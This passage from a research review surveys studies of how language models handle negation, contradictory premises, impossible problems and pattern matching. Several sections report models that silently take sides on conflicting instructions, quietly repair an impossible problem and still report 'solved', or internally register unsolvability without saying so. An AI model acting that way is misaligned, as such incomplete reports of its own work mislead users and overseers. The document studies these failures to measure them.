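Zhou and colleagues explain the errors differently. They studied six models of around 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Their 648 prompt pairs came from 162 questions, each written in four ways. A typical prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the model was right if it gave a correct continuation, such as "dog", a higher score than a wrong one, such as "frog". The models were right 92–97% of the time without the negation, but only 45–58% of the time with it. Guessing would give 50%.

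However, adding "not" shifted the relative probabilities of the two words in the right direction for 95–98% of the pairs. In an invented example, a model might assign "frog" 100 times the probability of "dog" after "An animal that is an amphibian is a", but only twice the probability once "not" is added. The negation has an effect, but "frog" is still the more likely word. By the test suggested earlier for telling a missing ability from an unreliable one, the ability to handle negation seems present but too weak to decide the answer.

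Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to "shortcut" attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. These heads link "amphibian" with "frog" and pass the association on, even when "not" comes between them. This is close to what Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension, which means answering by word association. To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention from carrying information from the rest of the prompt to the last token, from a certain layer onward. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69%.

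The paper calls this a great improvement, but the models still got about a third of the prompts wrong. The figures also slightly overstate how well the models did, because they use the starting layer that worked best for each model on those same prompts. So the shortcut heads explain some of the errors, but many remain unexplained.

The shortcuts seem to form early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In published copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. Accuracy would be expected to fall if the model learned which words go together before it learned to let "not" override those associations. This evidence is indirect because it tracks the model's accuracy rather than the heads.

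Zhou and colleagues also examined how the working part of the process handles negation. A model could suppress the negated concept or construct a meaning for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid". They found signs of both. In more than 80% of the prompts, the attention heads in at least one middle layer promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The heads suppressed words related to the original concept in just over 30%. An LLM decided which words counted as related, so the percentages are approximate.

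The two studies both found that information about "not" first moves to nearby words in the prompt, then reaches the last token in the middle layers. They also found that models weaken the original answer and promote alternatives, and that this process is still active when the model answers incorrectly.

Yoon and colleagues think the failure occurs because the correction itself is too weak, or points towards a favoured answer that happens to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues think the correction is sound but a separate process overrides it. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a correction can only be too weak relative to whatever opposes it.

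They also describe the alternatives differently, perhaps because their questions differ. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, so a model can construct a meaning for it. "Not the capital of Spain" doesn't suggest any particular city, so a model may default to one it already favours. Blocking the late attention heads on Yoon and colleagues' questions would help show whether the shortcut heads cause those errors too. If they do, models should stop repeating "Madrid".

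### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

How a question is negated can also affect the answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one problem, Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is probable that Savir will be there. One version is worded "Is it incorrect that it is probable…?" and another "Is it not correct that it is probable…?" Taken literally, they mean the same thing, and the answer to both is "No".

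The models were right 52.3% of the time when the negation was a prefix, as in "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it was the word "not". The prefix gave better results for 25 of the 29 models. Some of the best models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Prefix | "Not" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |

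A model that didn't understand these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so a score of 17.5% needs another explanation. Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, much like "It's correct, isn't it?" That reading reverses the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then score about 82% and Gemma 4 12B about 86%, both slightly higher than their scores with the prefix. These models probably understood the questions in a normal way that the answer key did not allow for.

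That explanation may be incomplete. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" can also sound like a request for agreement, yet accuracy on questions of this form was 56.5%, close to the 58.4% for "Is it false that…?" The word "not" does not cause problems everywhere it appears. Hasan and colleagues also turned off chain-of-thought reasoning wherever they could, so the models had little opportunity to identify ambiguous questions.

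### Did larger models do worse?

In 2023, several researchers reported that making models larger did not solve their problems with negation and might make them worse. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" in *Language models are not naysayers*, and measured how strongly the models favoured wrong words such as "painkiller". The smallest model in one family, with 125 million parameters, made the fewest errors. On an error scale from 0 to 1, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 0.083 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. Truong and colleagues linked this to larger models' tendency to memorize more of their training data.

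However, a small model may avoid "painkiller" only because it has not learned what ibuprofen is. The test also counted only words on a fixed list as errors, so it did not penalize meaningless completions. Yoon and colleagues' method is better here because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly.

Truong and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions helped more than making them larger. GPT-3 scored 26.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with "not" added, while its instruction-trained successor, InstructGPT, scored 64.0%. In a small trial, ChatGPT did well on some of the hardest examples, and the researchers warned that their main findings might not apply to newer models.

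García-Ferrero and colleagues used a much larger test, with 381,300 sentences generated from a database of word meanings. Models had to label each sentence true or false. The table shows the accuracy of two models on four types of sentence.

| Typical sentence | Correct answer | LLaMA 65B | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds | True | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds | False | 3.1% | 96.1% |
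| Bills are commonly part of human bodies | False | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies | True | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA 65B answered "True" to nearly everything, including the claim that human bodies have bills, so its drop from 96.3% to 3.1% is weak evidence of how it handles the word "never". Flan-T5-XXL's results are more informative, because it judged sentences without a negation well but called almost every negated sentence false, whether or not it was false. It seems to have treated the negation itself as a sign of falsehood.

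Recent evidence on whether larger models handle negation better is more encouraging than before, but still mixed. Yoon and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models repeated the original answer less often (61% for the 4B version, 53% for 12B and 37% for 27B). But Hasan and colleagues found that size helped little with "Does it not follow that…?", which can also sound like a request for agreement. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), which tests medical models on chest X-rays, reports that accuracy on one set of questions about absent findings was 70% for MedGemma 4B and only 15% for the 27B version. The right training can matter more than size. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters and extra training on negation beat a much larger model on a test where larger models tend to do worse.

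The best recent models can follow "not" through complicated rules. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with sets of rules in which "not" can have more than one meaning. A simple case has two rules: e is true if f is not true, and f is true if e is not true. Either e or f can be true, but not both. Whether e counts as true depends on the convention:

- If one consistent solution is enough, e is true.
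- If every consistent solution has to agree, e is not.
- A third convention calls e undefined.
- Under a fourth, a program tries to prove e step by step, and here it goes round in circles for ever.

The prompt specified which convention to use, and solvers supplied the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every problem in the main test right, while three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored 31% to 74%, depending on model and convention.

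Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with "not" in Bao and colleagues' problems, but repeated the original answer in about 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases. Given the first result, it can almost certainly process negation. The rule problems defined "not" exactly, and the model wrote out its reasoning, whereas someone reading the question about Spain may wonder whether "not" is a mistake. Researchers could separate these influences by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions with reasoning on and off, and with and without an instruction to take every word literally.

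## Do models notice when premises contradict each other?

A "not" in one premise can make it contradict the others. If a medical record lists a patient as allergic to penicillin in one line and not allergic in another, correct deduction can't show whether penicillin is safe for her. Small LLMs often reason as if there were no conflict. The best models of 2026 detect most conflicts in the hardest test so far, but they don't always report them clearly.

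### Why a contradiction is a special case

In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, inconsistent premises entail every statement. This is called the principle of explosion, and the proof takes three lines. Let A be "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and let B be any claim at all, such as "the Moon is made of cheese":

1. A is true, by the first premise.
2. So "A or B" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
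3. But A is false, by the second premise, so B must be the true part.

The definition of validity gives the same result. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Inconsistent premises cannot all be true, so every argument from them is valid. The same three lines also prove that the Moon is not made of cheese. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model that concluded its premises were inconsistent when a solver showed that both a claim and its opposite followed from them.

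A reasoner who only applies the rules of classical logic can therefore prove anything from a contradiction. A sensible reasoner has to notice the conflict and stop, or find out which premise is wrong. Paraconsistent logics instead block the proof, many of them at line 3. If A can be both true and false, "A or B" may be true because of A alone, so the falsity of A no longer guarantees B. Under such a logic, a hospital database with two conflicting records about one patient could still support conclusions about the other patients.

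### A chain with one link denied

Islam and colleagues added a contradiction to their chain problems. A typical problem reads: "If X₀ then X₁; if X₁ then X₂; if X₂ then X₃; if X₃ then X₄; if X₄ then X₅; if Y₀ then Y₁; X₀ holds; X₂ is false; is X₅ true?" X₀ and the first two rules imply X₂, which contradicts the last premise. The rule about Y is a distractor. The benchmark counts only "Indeterminate" as correct.

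The contradiction concerns X₂, not X₅, so a model can't find it just by comparing the question with the premises. It first has to work out that X₂ is true. The denial came before the chain in half of the problems and after it in the rest.

All seven instruction-tuned models had scored 100% on chains of 128 steps, but they almost completely failed here. Six never gave the right answer, and Mistral Small 3.2 24B gave it once in 320 problems. They usually answered "True". The reasoning models did better, with overall scores from 7.5% to 72.5%. The table shows six of the nine:

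| Reasoning model | Overall | Contradiction first | Contradiction last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 72.5% | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 72.5% | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.5% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.5% | 10% | 5% |

Four of these models did clearly better when the contradiction came last, just before the question. For gpt-oss 20B and Gemma 4 12B, the difference was one problem out of twenty. deepseek-r1:14b and phi4-reasoning:plus did better when the contradiction came first, so there is no general rule about position. The ninth model completed only seven problems.

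Islam and colleagues point out that their prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted, so a model may have noticed the conflict and still answered "True". "Indeterminate" normally means that the premises don't prove enough to settle the answer, which isn't the problem here. The prompt also told each model to act as a flawless logical reasoning engine, and in classical logic these premises imply both "X₅ is true" and its opposite.

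This objection could explain the zeros, but it explains the reasoning models' scores less well. The meaning of "Indeterminate" does not depend on where the contradiction appears, yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B scored 35 points higher when the contradiction came last. The model probably overlooked some of the earlier contradictions.

The 128-token limit also left the instruction-tuned models little room to work, though more room may not have been enough. Islam and colleagues found that one version of Gemma 4 12B scored 0% with this limit and another scored 7.5% with up to 6,144 tokens. They did not test any frontier models, which may do better.

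### Seeing the conflict and ignoring it

A model can also notice a contradiction and then reason as if it weren't there. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) found this in GPT-4o, now an old model. In one of the paper's problems, Anne is green or blue. Green people and blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. Anne must therefore be both cold and nice, which contradicts the premise that she is "not cold or not nice".

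The four questions are whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. Bao, Fu and Witbrock count "False" as the right answer to all of them, because they hold that deduction should stop once the premises conflict. A model that answered "Indeterminate", as Islam and colleagues wanted, would be marked wrong on all four.

GPT-4o answered "False" to 56% of 800 such questions. That figure doesn't show how often the model noticed the conflict. A model could overlook the conflict, work out that Anne is cold, and infer from the extra premise that she is not nice. It would then answer "False" to the last question for the wrong reason. Another model might notice the conflict but still answer "True" to "Anne is cold", because some of the premises support it.

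GPT-4o's written reasoning is more informative. When the premises were "A implies B", "A" and "not B", it often pointed out the inconsistency and then concluded B anyway. Bao, Fu and Witbrock call this tendency to continue a familiar deduction "logic inertia". They propose a four-stage training method to overcome it:

1. The model learns from worked examples that always check the premises before drawing conclusions.
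2. It learns to prefer solutions that stop at a contradiction to solutions that carry on.
3. It learns to respond in the same way to logically equivalent rules, such as "if green then cold" and "if not cold then not green".
4. It practises by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for each answer that agrees with a rule-following program and −1 for each that does not.

The next table shows how two Qwen models did on contradictions and on problems with several rewritten rules. The first row gives the 8B model's score after stage 1 only.

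| Training completed | 1.5B: contradictions | 1.5B: rewritten rules | 8B: contradictions | 8B: rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 3 | 100% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| Stage 3 | 34.4% | 99.3% | 34.4% | 100% |
| Stage 4 | 100% | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

Stage 3 taught the models to ignore changes in wording, but it also made them ignore changes that mattered, such as an added contradiction. Stage 4 corrected the second problem, although the smaller model became somewhat worse at handling rewritten rules.

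The perfect scores probably overstate what the models learned. The training and test problems came from a single template, so a model could learn to recognise the kind of premise that signals a contradiction. Bao, Fu and Witbrock also tested a smaller trained model on contradictory pairs of everyday sentences from the MNLI collection. It scored 89.4%, compared with 34.1% after ordinary training, but a model that called every pair contradictory would score 100% on that test. The paper also reports two scores on contradictions, 97.2% and 0%, for what appears to be the same comparison model.

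### Impossible engineering problems

Frontier models do much better than GPT-4o, at least in mechanics. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of problems. Each pair had a solvable problem and a version with one number or assumption changed to make the situation physically impossible. The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, but the model had to end its reply with "solved" or "cannot solve".

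In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads on the beam raise its left end by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm lower than before. To notice the conflict, a model has to work out how the beam moves, much as it has to work out that X₂ is true in the chain test.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at mechanics does not fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of a separate set of 25 ordinary problems, fewer than the 19 Opus 4.8 solved, but it rejected 28 of the flawed problems to Opus 4.8's seven.

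A model that often gives up can reject flawed problems without noticing the flaws. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected ten flawed problems and 14 solvable ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models rarely rejected solvable problems, and they named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 correct rejections.

Models sometimes identified a flaw but still did not reject the problem. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems, but all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". On the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the beam's behaviour, ignored the reading and gave the answer for a lifted beam. A program that read only the final status would miss the inconsistency, which an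 engineer would find by reading the whole reply.

Older models made worse errors. Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the beam had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculations. The newer models were also unreliable on some problems. On 20 flawed problems about single textbook topics, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies, and only 11 of those 23 stated the flaw.

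Yang and Wang later retested four models from one company, replacing the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for a description of the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, though three of the four also solved fewer of the solvable ones. "Cannot solve" poorly describes a problem that a model has just repaired and solved. The retest supports the objection to the chain test by showing that the available answers affect whether a model reports a conflict.

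### Conflicting instructions and documents

Users can also give instructions that contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that also had to contain at least ten. When asked whether instructions conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when asked to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them in only 45% of cases. In most of those cases, it asked which instruction to follow. GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning the conflicts 97.5% of the time.

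Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap when they told five small and mid-sized models to play two opposing roles at once. The models said the roles were incompatible in 72% of direct checks, but in only 22% of replies to ordinary tasks. They often took one side without saying so. When told to be both buyer and seller, they favoured the buyer in 48% of replies and the seller in 14%. Some of the other pairs, such as "helpful" and "cautious", are not true contradictions, so a model that tries to be both has not necessarily overlooked a contradiction.

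Models can also fail to report strict conflicts. In *VCIFBench* (2026), models had to write about videos under requirements that were reasonable separately but impossible to satisfy together. They pointed out the conflict in only 60 of 1,000 responses.

When documents conflict, a model may have to report a disagreement that it can't resolve. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two conflicting facts in a long text and asked models a question about them. With texts of about 1,000 words, the models nearly always gave one answer and didn't mention the other. The prompt had told them to answer with only a full name. When the researchers removed that instruction, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority.

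In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked the models to answer the questions using those pages. They split each answer into separate claims and had an LLM compare every claim with every page. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer made almost no difference, and the largest drop for GPT-5.4 Mini was from 51.3% to 50.2%.

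These figures make the answers look more one-sided than they were. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of relevant pages that contradicted each claim, which averaged 14.6% across all claims for GPT-5.4 Mini. Since about half the claims were disputed, the average for those can't have been much above 28%. The model was mostly repeating the majority view, which is reasonable, but it should have mentioned the minority view. All three models were small or mid-sized, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

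### Signals inside the models

If models can notice a conflict without reporting it, their internal activations may contain signs that they noticed. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for such signs in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used questions that have no answer because they break a rule of mathematics or programming. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answer "0".

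Du and Hu found a direction in the activations, similar to the negation signal described earlier, that separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. Given one question of each kind, this direction identified the impossible one about 94% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether the models use the signal that researchers can detect, Du and Hu strengthened or weakened it while four of the models were answering. In the clearest cases, this changed whether the model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random change did. The signal can therefore influence the answer, though it often fails to do so in normal use. It is less certain what the signal represents, because Du and Hu found and tested it on the same types of question. It may respond to familiar warning signs, such as a zero under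 a fraction, rather than to impossibility in general.

Du and Hu think models answer impossible questions because the internal signal that a question is impossible is not connected to the process that makes them refuse harmful requests. The directions for the signal and for refusal are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean they were the same. But a question about an undefined cotangent has little in common with a harmful request, so there is no strong reason to expect one process to handle both. The signal's direction is closer to one that separates replies that recognise the problem from replies that do not, with a cosine of about 0.40.

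Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, came closer to testing whether models notice contradictions. They used 1,102 unsolvable mathematics problems, made by removing necessary information from solvable problems or adding contradictory information. For each of seven models, they trained one probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) to predict whether a problem was solvable, and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable.

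When the models made up an answer to an unsolvable problem, the second probe's reading changed more than the first's. Warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable had a similar effect. For Gemma 4 31B, the stronger of two general warnings changed only the second probe's verdict in 55.2% of cases and only the first's in 8.4%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that warnings mainly change a model's statements about a problem, not its knowledge of it.

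That conclusion is plausible, but the probes measure what the model says better than what it knows. Both read the activations while the model was writing its solution, when the text often showed whether the model was treating the problem as solvable. This made the second probe's task easier, and it was more accurate than the first in every model. The first probe was weak in Llama 3.1 8B, where it ranked a solvable and an unsolvable problem correctly only 65.5% of the time. In that model, at least, some made-up answers may come from a failure to recognise that the problem is unsolvable.

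## What does "pattern matching" mean, and what does it predict?

Pattern matching is hard to test as an explanation. When the term is used loosely, it can fit any result after the fact, so it doesn't predict any particular result. Floridi and colleagues' argument about imitated explanations has the same weakness.

To make a prediction, researchers need to know in advance which new questions a pattern matcher could answer. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for not specifying this, and propose a definition that does so for simple tasks.

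### A definition based on swaps

The definition applies to tasks with a fixed number of input symbols and a single output symbol. It compares fragments of the input that occupy the same positions. Two fragments have a shared context if the training data contain both of them with the rest of the input unchanged. They are functionally k-equivalent if:

1. they have at least k shared contexts in the training data, and
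2. they gave the same output in every one of those contexts.

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalising by swapping k-equivalent fragments of inputs. It can therefore only work on inputs inside k-coverage, which are those in the training data and those that a series of such swaps can turn into a training input.

Suppose a model answers questions made up of a name, a relation and a detail. This takes two steps: identifying the person, then finding the detail. The training data are:

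| Name | Relation | Detail | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | mother | birthplace | Leeds |
| Ben | aunt | birthplace | Leeds |
| Anna | mother | job | dentist |
| Cara | neighbour | pet | parrot |

"Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" share one context, "birthplace", and have the same answer there, so they are equivalent at k = 1. The question "Ben, aunt, job" is not in the data, but replacing "Ben, aunt" with "Anna, mother" produces one that is. The original question is therefore inside coverage, and the predicted answer is "dentist".

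"Cara, neighbour, job" is outside coverage because "Cara, neighbour" shares no context with any other pair. A pattern matcher has no basis for an answer, even if Anna's mother, Ben's aunt and Cara's neighbour are all the same woman.

The example also shows why k matters. Being born in Leeds is weak evidence that two people are the same person, so "dentist" could easily be wrong. If the answers also matched for age and shoe size, the swap would be much safer, but a single mismatch would rule it out.

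Coverage depends only on the training data and not on the model. Researchers can therefore calculate it before they test anything.

### Does coverage predict success?

Chang and colleagues trained models from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The main experiment used 50 meaningless symbols, and randomly generated tables determined the result of each step. After training a model on 10,000 examples, they tested it on new combinations of steps it had already seen. They grouped the test questions by the highest k at which each was still inside coverage.

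Accuracy rose with k. On questions with little supporting evidence, it improved only late in training, even though training went through the data 50,000 times. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long training lasted.

The result outside coverage is unsurprising, because the tables were random and nobody could have worked out the outcome of a step that never appeared in training. The rise with k is more informative. With only 5,000 examples, every test question built from familiar steps was already inside coverage at k = 1. A learner that relied on a single shared context could have answered them all, but the real models needed more evidence.

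Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a pattern matcher needs. For a two-step task with n symbols, a learner that requires k shared contexts can answer every question built from familiar steps once the number of training examples N reaches roughly

N = nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. When k is 2 or more, there are tasks for which fewer examples are not enough.

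A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Let p be the fraction of the n³ possible inputs that appear in the training data. About n different fragments lead to each middle value (the person, in the example above). Any two of these fragments share np² contexts on average. When that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ. Each fragment needs at least one such partner among about n candidates, so n(np²)ᵏ must be about 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

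The measured exponent was 2.26, almost exactly the value for k = 2. With that exponent, doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same when Chang and colleagues increased the model's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the larger model's data requirement grew about as fast. The exponent for Mamba, a different type of neural network, was also within the predicted range.

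### When one symbol matters twice

In the family example, the relation word stops mattering once the model has identified the person. Chang and colleagues also built a task in which the second symbol, equivalent to the relation word, affects both steps. "Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" are then not interchangeable even if they refer to the same woman, because "mother" and "aunt" can lead to different answers in the second step. The model can only swap phrases that share a relation word, so it has to learn a separate set of equivalences for each word.

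The models went from failure to complete success on the ordinary two-step task at about 20,000 examples, but they still fell short on the new task with 50,000 examples, out of about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. Making the model larger did not help much. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its activations still represented the same middle value differently depending on the second symbol. Coverage limits what pattern matching can do, but models can still fail on cases within it.

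Chains of thought solved only part of the problem. When Chang and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate values before the answer, the exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, because this turns a long problem into a series of one-step problems. But when one symbol was needed twice, the models still made errors under conditions sufficient for the ordinary task, probably because the intermediate value does not contain everything required for the next step.

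These were small models working on artificial tasks, and the random tables deliberately excluded other ways of generalising, including two that Chang and colleagues describe. A learner can use a general property of an operation, for example by working out 5 + 3 from 3 + 5 because order does not matter in addition. It can also learn an operation in one step and reuse it in another. Ordinary language and mathematics allow both, so a commercial LLM might correctly answer questions outside coverage.

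Nobody can calculate coverage for a commercial LLM, because its inputs vary in length and its developer rarely publishes the training data. Researchers instead test these models with questions that resemble well-known ones but have different answers.

### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so there was nothing left to explain. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine LLMs and 100 people. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the models.

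| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine LLMs | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In about 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model recited a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Remembered answers would explain why models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they knew best, whereas a general weakness at reasoning would not.

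However, a model that has memorized a riddle does not necessarily repeat the original answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered versions.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but this removed only eight of 600, so most participants had no remembered answer to misapply. Each person also saw three original and three altered riddles, so they could have noticed that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each riddle separately. People who know the riddles well might make some of the same errors as the models.

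The altered riddles can also be misleading, because "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining even when a cowboy just arrived on Sunday and left on Monday. The prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used an extended reasoning mode. With more time to reason, the models might have noticed that there was no trick.

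These errors fall outside Chang and colleagues' definition of pattern matching, which only allows swaps that have never changed the answer in training. The models treated two riddles as equivalent although the difference between them changed the answer. The shortcut heads that link "amphibian" with "frog" despite a "not" cause a similar error. The formal definition identifies questions that a pattern matcher has no basis for answering, while the looser idea of answering by resemblance predicts that the model will give the familiar answer even when it is wrong.

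### Familiar symbols with new meanings

The rules in a model's prompt can also conflict with what it learned in training. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models programs in a simplified version of C and a complete set of formal rules for running them. The models had to predict the final value of every variable.

Two versions of the test changed the rules. One swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. The other replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. A model has to follow the supplied rules in both versions, but only the swapped symbols have a familiar meaning that conflicts with the rules. These are some of the results on 162 short programs:

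| Model | Ordinary symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 25% | 12% | 5% |

QwQ 32B could usually apply rules for symbols it had hardly ever seen, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain its 7% score on swapped symbols. It probably kept reading "+" as addition. In a separate check, most models matched the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could read the notation. A chain of thought greatly improved Llama 3.3 70B's score with ordinary symbols but not with swapped ones, since writing out the steps does not help if every step uses the wrong meaning.

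Models do not always follow the familiar meanings of symbols, though. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in another notation, with fewer and larger steps, QwQ 32B scored 71% on swapped symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no difficulty with either notation. On much longer, computer-generated programs, Gemini's score fell from 69% with ordinary symbols to 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped ones. Most of the drop with swapped symbols also occurred with new symbols, so conflict with familiar meanings can explain only a small part of it.

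The models might also have failed because predicting every variable takes many steps. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore tried a task with a much shorter answer. The model only had to decide whether a program would run or break a rule, and if so, which rule. With "*" and "/" swapped, for example, "n / 0" is a harmless multiplication and "n * 0" causes an error. Open-weight models still did especially poorly when the symbols were swapped or new. Long answers therefore don't fully explain the failures, although a model may still have to trace several steps to discover that a variable is zero.

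### GSM-Symbolic and the reversal curse

Researchers often cite two older findings as evidence of pattern matching. The first comes from GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the variants, and concluded that LLMs lacked genuine reasoning.

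Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models using statistics that account for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

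The researchers also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, in some cases asking for a Python program instead of a written solution. The results suggested several causes, including weak arithmetic and difficulty keeping track of quantities. They found explanations other than patterns learned in training for all but two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B.

The other models may still have been affected, because 100 original problems may be too few to reveal a small decline. But the number of models that declined is weaker evidence than it seems. They all answered the same problems, so if the variants were harder, every model's score would have dropped. The retest included no frontier models.

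In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four other models on altered versions of the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and changes in layout, but all four did poorly when a problem rested on an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

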